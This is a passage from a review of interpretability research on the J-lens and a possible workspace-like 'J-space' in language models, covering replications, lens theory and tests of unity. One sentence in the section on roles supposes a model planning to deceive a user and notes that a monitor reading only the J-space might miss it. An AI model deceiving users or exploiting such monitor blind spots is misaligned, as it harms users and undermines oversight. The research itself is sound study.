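| Rhyming couplets and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step result is the most troubling, because it fits the objection that swapping "France" works only by swapping part of "Paris" along with it. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia suspect that their questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris, where adding roughly the same shift to any country's vector gives its capital's. If so, swapping the intermediate should work relatively better for pairs without such a shift, which probably include animals and their numbers of legs. Researchers could measure how well the shift fits each pair and check whether that fit predicts which swap works better. They should compare the swaps layer by layer, because swapping the answer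 is bound to work close to the output.

The team suggests that experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities could explain the rhyme and sum results. A test that doesn't use the lens could help distinguish between these explanations. In Claude, directions derived from averaged activations redirected the sums at the same layers as the lens did. If such directions also redirect Qwen's sums, the problem is in the lens or the code. Otherwise, Qwen may not compute these sums through the same intermediate results.

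Nanda still believes that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, which the J-space approximates. He is less sure about the detailed claims about its structure, and suspects that some may not generalise across models.

The blocks of similar layers are one such detail. In Qwen, the team saw four or five bands, including two or three overlapping ones where Claude has a single long block. Using few prompts could have made the pattern less clear. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested the effect of prompt count on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images. The broad division between early and late layers was visible with a lens built from a single prompt, and the pattern with 100 prompts closely resembled the one with 1,000. So 25 prompts should be enough to show the main division, though perhaps not its exact edges.

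The number of bands also depends on the lens. On the same Qwen 3.6 model, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports only two or three bands when the R-lens supplies the vectors. The number of bands is therefore not a reliable count of the stages in the network's processing. The post also repeated the MLP gain measurement on this model and found that, as in Claude, MLP blocks in the later workspace layers amplified J-lens directions significantly more than the directions along which a neuron writes.

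### Chinese tokens that mark ambiguous text

Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, so the J-lens can find contents in Qwen that have no single-token name in English. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four such tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". Until the line break, the text looks like ordinary prose. Words for "song" and "poem" appeared in the lens shortly afterwards. When the researchers added text that made the meaning clear, the four tokens were much less prominent and the genre words appeared earlier.

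The tokens also appear on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. The evidence that they affect behaviour comes from the steering described earlier, which used six prompts and 50 responses to each. Given the pun that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the unedited model recognised the wordplay, but one steered response praised the egg's nutritional value.

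This is suggestive, but the researchers picked prompts on which the tokens were prominent and used the strongest steering that left the model coherent. Steering at any single position had no effect. They acknowledge that the steering might simply be damaging the model.

If the finding holds up, the J-space can represent both the concepts the model is using and what it is about to do, such as working out what a sentence means. But the tokens might not be specific to ambiguity, because the R-lens showed a similar Chinese token, meaning "what is this?", at layer 6 during an unambiguous two-step question. Such tokens may signal more generally that the model still has something to work out. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar J-space contents, and the phrase-based method of Gong and colleagues could be used to look for them.

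### Smaller open models

*JLence* reports reproducing five of its six main findings in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The sixth, that interventions affect only flexible tasks, did not reproduce. On a question that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of the largest model, six layers before the logit lens did, and ranked "France" close behind.

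The France-to-China swap also worked, changing the capital, language, continent and currency. The replication included a useful control, applying the same swap to a question about Germany.

| Model | Continent of France after the swap | Capital of Germany after the same swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Asia (70%) | Berlin drops from 48% to 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Asia (90%) | Beijing stays at about 0.5% |
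| Gemma-2-9B | Asia (96%) | Beijing rises to 72% |

Swapping France and China should not change answers about Germany. In two of these models it did, so the edit seems to have replaced European countries in general with China. The four correct answers about China still show that one edit has several effects, but the representation those answers share may be much less specific than "France".

The edit may also have been too strong. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a post accompanying lenses for 36 open models, reports that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and work better when applied to fewer layers. Repeating the Germany control at several strengths and ranges of layers would show whether any setting changes only the answers about France.

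The replication on GPT-2 failed, as the logit lens beat the J-lens at almost every layer. Varying the method ruled out some explanations for this. Building the lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30 or correcting for a bias towards common tokens made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where a few coordinates can be enormous, improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

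The most likely explanations are still the two given earlier, GPT-2's suitability for the logit lens and the focus on next-token prediction, along with the models' very small size. Without any swaps, the replication provides little evidence about whether GPT-2 has a shared space.

Errors in the code can also go unnoticed. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers. Recording the activation entering a layer instead of the one leaving it produced a lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published one, a difference that looks like ordinary noise. The corrected code reached 0.998. Checking new code against a published lens would make failed replications much easier to interpret.

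In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle trained a classifier on statistics of the J-lens output to predict when Gemma 4 E4B would answer a trivia question wrongly. Without retraining, the classifier gave wrong answers a higher error score than right ones 74–78% of the time on other small Gemma models. This shows that the lens output carries similar information about errors across related models. The result would be stronger evidence about the J-space if these statistics predicted errors better than the model's ordinary confidence in its answer.

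### Decisions and roles outside the J-space

Some later papers found information that matters to a model but is missing from its J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, which sometimes adopts a value shown in the prompt when it works on arithmetic problems. The researchers swapped parts of the activation between runs in which the model adopted the value and runs in which it did not.

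Without a swap, the model adopted the value 46.7% of the time. Swapping the J-space component left this rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether the component contained 5 J-lens vectors or 200. Swapping everything else reduced the rate to zero. The lens showed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which the paper interprets as narration.

The drop to zero is unsurprising, since most of the activation lies outside the J-space. The failure of the J-space swap is the important result, because the J-space component was what redirected Claude's answers to two-step questions. But the rest of the activation might work by writing the decision into the J-space at later layers, as it often seemed to in Claude. Clamping the J-space coordinates would test this.

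In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space represents who did what to whom, which Gurnee and colleagues had left open. To separate a person's role from word order, they wrote sets of four sentences in which the same person, such as a doctor, either acts or is acted on and is mentioned either first or second. They used both the J-lens and the R-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B and two Gemma 3 models.

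A linear probe identified the role almost perfectly from the full activation, even for pairs of people it had not been trained on. It did little better than chance from the J-space component, and worse than it did from a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Pushing the activation along a direction for the role changed which person two of the models named, but it didn't change how the models distinguished the two roles any more than control pushes did.

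This makes it unlikely that these models track roles in the J-space. A safety monitor that reads only the J-space might therefore not distinguish a model planning to deceive a user from a user planning to deceive a model. The result isn't evidence against the J-space storing concepts. The model's working memory could also be larger than the part that J-lens vectors identify.

Dawlah and colleagues also ablated the ten most active lens directions. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this impaired the model's ability to identify roles more than its recall of the people involved, but the other two models showed no such difference. They ablated at one layer, so later layers may have compensated. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, identifying roles may depend on concepts in the J-space even if the roles are represented elsewhere.

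### What the lens selects for

On the other side, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found that J-lens directions have distinctive properties in four open models. They also showed that the lens favours these properties by construction. If J is the averaged Jacobian and v is a direction of length 1, then

|J v| = size × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

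*Size* is the average length of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. Each consistency lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the effect remains after averaging. If a push has an effect of length 1 in each of two contexts, the average effect has length 1 when the two effects point the same way and 0 when they point in opposite directions. The lens therefore gives most weight to directions with large effects that stay similar across later positions and from one text to another.

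The lens favours lasting, widely useful contents, which a global workspace should also contain, so part of the resemblance between the J-space and a workspace comes from the method. The theory also shows that a direction the lens favours can account for almost any share of the activation's variance, so the J-space's small share is not in itself evidence of a special store.

But a network doesn't have to contain directions that score well on all three factors. In the open models, J-lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones, and the lens ordered directions by these properties much better than standard methods for finding the main patterns in activations. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether such directions form a workspace. Their results support the claim that several models contain widely consistent directions, but don't show that different parts of a network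 use those directions.

### Does model size explain the differences?

*JLence* argues that selective effects appear only in models larger than 9 billion parameters. This would explain why ablations and language swaps affected Claude selectively but changed the small models' behaviour more broadly. But *JLence* also approximated the J-space differently, so size is only one possible cause.

Its comparison of lenses shows why a trend among small models can mislead. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens at predicting the model's next token. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens was right 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The J-lens's apparent improvement with size did not extend to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it was worse than the logit lens on this measure through most of the network.

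The evidence that model size affects lens quality is better. The R-lens's advantage over the J-lens grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. A failed J-lens test on a large open model could therefore be due to a poor lens. Ostrow and colleagues found that the properties they measured were concentrated in fewer directions in Qwen3-14B than in their other models, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

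A proper test would run the same swaps and ablations, with the same code, on several sizes of one model family. The tasks would have to be ones that even the smallest model can do, because a model that can't answer a two-step question has no intermediate step to swap. The computing required is manageable. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia built a rough lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs, using four prompts.

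### When the structure appears in training

Comparing the Olmo 3 lenses from different points in training requires a correction. For a direction v, the lens computes

Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv

The first term appears because the residual stream carries v forward unchanged, whatever the network has learned. When this term is removed, lens directions from the untrained and fully trained models have a cosine similarity of 0.008. Including it raises the similarity to 0.509, which could make it look as if half the structure exists before training. The corrected similarity to the final model rises steadily over training.

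So training creates almost all of what the lens adds to the residual stream's own coordinates. The measurements don't test behaviour, so they don't show when the model begins to use shared representations. Running the France-to-China swap at each checkpoint would test that directly.

Pretraining seems to be enough for a basic J-space, since Gurnee and colleagues found one in Claude's base model. Post-training then adds the assistant's own perspective and signs that the model monitors itself, which Dehaene and colleagues consider one of the study's most striking results. They describe the base model as having generally available information without self-monitoring. Consistent with this, open models also gained the ability to report injected concepts through post-training.

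Olmo would be a good model for checking this outside Anthropic because its developers release versions from each stage of training. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* announces lenses for two post-training stages, but its creator had not uploaded any when writing the announcement.

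## Whether the accessible representations form one space

Most of the tests so far examine one representation at a time. The France-to-China swap can show that a network uses one representation of a country for several purposes, but not that countries, planned rhymes and the intermediate results of sums all belong to the same space, because each might be accessible through its own circuits.

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims about models like Claude, each stronger than the one before:

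- *Privileged set.* The model can report certain representations, reason with them and put them to flexible use.
- *Privileged stream.* These representations also form a unified whole, for example because they all interact with the same mechanisms.
- *Global workspace.* The stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, connecting specialised modules and sending them all the same information.

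They consider the evidence for a privileged set of representations strong. They also see signs of a unified stream, but are not fully convinced. Still, they think it somewhat likely that further research will find a deep reason why these representations have so much in common.

### What unity would require

The contents of a unified stream would compete for limited room, influence which contents enter next, and take effect through shared mechanisms. Their influence on what enters next could keep the contents consistent as the situation changes, and it would support reasoning, where each step has to follow from earlier ones.

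To show that different kinds of content share a single store, researchers have to fill the store with one kind and check whether less room remains for another. A limit on the total number of contents is not enough, because separate stores would also produce one. For example, a network with one store for up to 12 numbers and another for up to 13 words can never hold more than 25 contents, but filling one store doesn't reduce the room in the other.

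### How much the J-space contains

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by approximating each activation with more and more of them. They stopped counting when an extra vector improved the approximation by less than an extra random direction did. The count varied with the text, but it was near zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 and levelled off at about 25 in the workspace layers. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained.

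A small number of active vectors is weak evidence of a special store. Superposition works only while few concepts are active, so we would expect a limit on active concepts everywhere in the network. Researchers would have to show that the J-space has a separate limit.

The number of vectors also differs from the number of concepts. Butlin and colleagues note that a vocabulary can contain separate tokens for "dog", "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", so one concept may count several times. The lens also misses concepts that have no token of their own, which may include "sheepdog", or a dog as the one acting rather than the one acted on. Dehaene and colleagues compare the count with the three or four items people can usually keep in working memory, and suspect that many of the 25 words describe different aspects of a single object or scene.

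To count ideas instead of vectors, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read comma-separated lists of 80 words. They counted a list word as present at a comma if it ranked in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one workspace layer.

| Type of list | List words present at a comma |
|---|---|
| Unrelated words | About six of those already read, however long the list |
| One category, such as animals | Nearly all 80 after the first few words, including those the model has not read yet |
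| Four categories in blocks of 20 | Mostly the current category, which disappears within a few words of the next one's start |

In any single layer, only one or two of the unrelated words were present. With related words, the list filled up almost immediately. After "shark" alone, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". In a list that switched from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. The researchers conclude that the model uses many word vectors together to represent a category, and that it has much less room for unrelated ideas.

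Much of this has a simpler explanation. The J-lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, and a list of animals makes more animals likely. Once a colour appears, more colours become likely instead. The animals may therefore disappear because the model has become less likely to say them, not because there is no room for them. There is also little need to keep earlier words active, since attention can retrieve them from the positions where they occurred. This could explain why so few unrelated words are present.

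Gurnee and colleagues point out that words remain present throughout their own block, so the passage of text alone does not clear them. But each new animal also makes another animal likely, which could explain why the animal words remain. A better test would put neutral text between the animals and the colours. If the animal words stayed active when no more animals were likely, and disappeared only when the colours began, displacement would be the more plausible explanation.

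### Mental arithmetic alongside another thought

A more direct test of whether the representations share one space is to give the model two things to concentrate on at once. Gurnee and colleagues did this by extending the experiment in which the model copies a sentence while concentrating on something else. They instructed it to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals in one version, and to concentrate on citrus fruits while working out 3² − 2 in another.

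The researchers took the tokens where one task's content appeared in the J-lens's top ten and measured how often the other task's content appeared there too. To find the rate expected by chance, they compared readings from separate prompts that each gave only one of the instructions.

| Contents | Overlap when given together | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
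| A concept and the answer to a sum | 9% | 29% |

In the middle of "crookedly", words for citrus fruits and farm animals appeared together. When the second task was a sum, the fruit words appeared in the middle of "crookedly" and the answer appeared at a different token, "on". The model mostly managed both tasks by alternating between them.

When the model did both tasks, the answer to the sum reached the lens's top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task. Dehaene and colleagues describe this as a moderate drop in performance, but these figures measure how often the answer appeared in the lens's top five, not whether the model could give the right answer. Asking for the answer afterwards would test that. The lower rate also explains some of the gap between the observed overlap and the overlap expected by chance. If the answer appeared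 at about a quarter fewer tokens, the overlap expected by chance would fall from 29% to about 22%, which is still far above the observed 9%.

This is the best evidence so far that different kinds of content depend on the same limited resource. Two concepts barely interfered with each other, but concepts did interfere with the sum, which is the opposite of what we would expect if numbers and words had separate stores. A fixed number of slots does not explain the weak interference between concepts well either. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that task difficulty may matter. The sum and the concept might also need the same later circuits, and so compete for processing rather than storage. If storage is the limit, adding more concepts one at a time should eventually make them exclude each other too.

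### Shared routes in and out

The reasoning experiments show that earlier contents influence later ones, since replacing 21 with 63 in the middle of a sum changes everything the model computes from it. Butlin and colleagues count this as evidence of integration, but note that it does not show that all the current contents jointly shape what comes next. The model could reason from 21 to 42 to 49 without other active contents having any influence. The mixed-embedding experiment has a similar limit. It shows that one country excludes another when both are candidates for the same word, but unrelated contents might not exclude each other.

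The relay heads are the clearest candidate for a shared mechanism by which contents take effect. Disabling them impairs reports of many concepts, but they may carry only part of the J-space.

### The space that the J-space approximates

Butlin and colleagues use the name *W-space* for whichever representations act as a workspace, if a model has one. The J-space might leave out some of these representations and include directions outside the W-space. Experiments on the whole J-space would then give distorted results, and could make a unified stream look fragmented or its capacity look smaller than it is.

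Gurnee and colleagues propose a way to compare two candidates for such a space. For a set of directions F, let d_F(x) be the distance from an activation x to the nearest combination of a few directions in F. The difference between F and another set G is

Δ(F, G) = √(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²)

where the average runs over activations that the model actually produces. The result is zero if both sets approximate every activation equally well.

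However, two sets can do this without representing the same contents. Suppose F contains only the direction (1, 0), G contains only (0, 1), and every activation is a multiple of (1, 1). Each activation is then equally far from F and G; (1, 1), for example, is at distance 1 from both. Δ is therefore zero even though F and G share no direction. Researchers would still need swaps and ablations to find out which directions the model uses.

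### Why circuits would settle on a common code

Nanda argues that the model has a working memory that stores some intermediate results during a single pass through its layers, which is a narrower claim than that it has a global workspace. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to work out 7 first. Its layers communicate through the residual stream, so the stream must contain the 7 in some form, probably as a direction. This is a good argument for a working memory, but it doesn't establish a common code, because the 7 could be stored in a direction that only the next step uses.

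The argument for a common code depends on concepts with many uses, such as the "basketball" that a model retrieves when it reads "Michael Jordan". The model might use this concept later to answer a question about which sport he played, or to process a mention of a stadium in a news story. Other players' names lead to the same concept. Nanda compares a shared direction to well-organised software, in which separate parts exchange information through a clear interface.

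Nanda suggests that circuits settle on one direction because training has a slight bias towards the one that makes the model output the word. A slight bias could be enough because it accumulates over many examples. Suppose each training example adds a push of length 1, of which 0.1 always points in the word's direction and the rest points in a random direction. After n examples, the consistent parts add up to 0.1n, but the random parts mostly cancel and add up to only about √n.

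- After 100 examples, both totals are about 10.
- After 10,000 examples, the consistent total is 1,000 and the random total is about 100, so the code points almost exactly in the word's direction.

Real training is much less tidy, but the hypothesis predicts that codes for common concepts will align with their words earlier in training than codes for rare ones. Researchers could test this by deriving concept directions from averaged activations at several training checkpoints of an open model such as Olmo.

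The hypothesis explains why many circuits would use the same direction for "basketball", but not why "basketball" and 42 would compete for capacity or why the same heads would carry both. A network could have a common code for every concept without a unified stream. Nanda takes no strong position on whether the working memory resembles a global workspace.

### The four conditions of workspace theory

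Butlin and colleagues summarise global workspace theory in four conditions. The evidence for Claude meets them only in part.

| Condition | What the theory requires | What researchers have found in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Specialised subsystems do sophisticated work in parallel | No evidence of clearly separate modules |
| Bottleneck | The subsystems connect through a workspace with limited capacity | Few J-lens vectors are active at once, but later layers can also read information outside the J-space |
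| Global broadcast | Every module receives the workspace's contents | Several kinds of question can draw on one representation, and some heads specialise in relaying J-space content |
| Selection | Current contents influence what enters next, so the workspace can coordinate complex tasks | Earlier intermediate results influence later ones, but the entry mechanism is unknown |

Global broadcast is harder to define in a transformer because transformers lack clear modules. In the original theory, even computations that do not use the workspace's contents directly take place inside modules that receive them. A transformer may instead have many circuits that neither read the J-space nor belong to any module that does. In that case, influencing a wide range of circuits would not be the same as reaching every module.

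The line-length experiment suggests that information can also bypass the J-space. This alone is not evidence against a workspace, since people showed something similar in the masked-number experiments.

Butlin and colleagues do not object to calling the J-space a global workspace. They think some of these conditions may be specific to humans, and note that even the human brain may not meet them all.

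### The neuroscientists' reading and their tests

Dehaene and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. They put more weight on what the J-space does than on how the network implements it, and they are impressed that representations selected only for being reportable also support flexible reasoning. They suggest that brains and language models may have arrived at the same general solution to a computational problem. A transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass, but they think successive layers, and text that the model writes and reads back, may partly make up for this.

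They also suggest that the active words in the J-space may be best understood as a single state of mind rather than dozens of independent items, which implies more unity than Butlin and colleagues are ready to accept. The sudden switch from animals to colours fits this suggestion, but a change in the model's predictions about the upcoming text could also explain it.

They propose several tests from research on people and animals. One, mentioned earlier, uses a picture of rising contrast. If entry to the J-space is all-or-none, early layers should respond gradually while the J-space switches on at a threshold. At that threshold, repeated trials should split into two groups, depending on whether the picture enters the J-space. A transformer normally computes the same activations for the same input, so researchers would have to vary the picture or the surrounding text slightly between trials.

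Dehaene and colleagues also expect entry to depend on whether other contents already occupy the workspace. Researchers could test this by showing the model the faint picture while it does mental arithmetic. If the picture needed more contrast to enter the workspace during the arithmetic, but not during an equally difficult task outside the J-space, that would be good evidence of a shared limit.

In people, the workspace can process only one thing at a time, so a second stimulus may have to wait hundreds of milliseconds. Claude resembles this when it alternates between a concept and a sum, but not when it represents two concepts at the same token.

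Another test is whether the J-space is needed to connect two items across a delay. The preliminary results with "violin" and "river", described earlier, suggest that it is. The comparison with animals is imperfect, because an animal has to keep a tone in mind until the next stimulus arrives, whereas a transformer can use attention to retrieve "violin" from earlier in the text. The J-space might help the model identify which earlier word matters, rather than keep that word active throughout the delay.

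A third test uses sequences such as AAAAB. After four As, the simplest local prediction is another A, but someone who has learned the whole pattern expects a B. People can make the local prediction even when asleep or in a coma, while the global prediction seems to require consciousness. In a language model, ablating the J-space should therefore impair only the global prediction. This test needs careful design, because attention heads that copy what followed earlier examples of a pattern could predict the B without any workspace.

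Dehaene and colleagues also raise the possibility of a divided model with two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient. The networks with two barely mixed residual streams, described at the start, would be a natural place to look for one. If such a network had two separate J-spaces, researchers could check whether their tests for a unified stream give a negative result on it.

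### How contents enter

Nobody has yet identified the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that the same information can be present or absent depending on the question, which suggests that something like attention selects what the task requires. But they have not identified the components that do this or what those components respond to.

Finding the components that admit content to the J-space would provide much better evidence about whether it is unified than counting active vectors. If the same components admitted countries, rhymes and numbers, and responded to what was already in the J-space, the case for a unified stream would be strong. If each kind of content entered through different components, the J-space would look more like a collection of accessible representations that the same lens can find.
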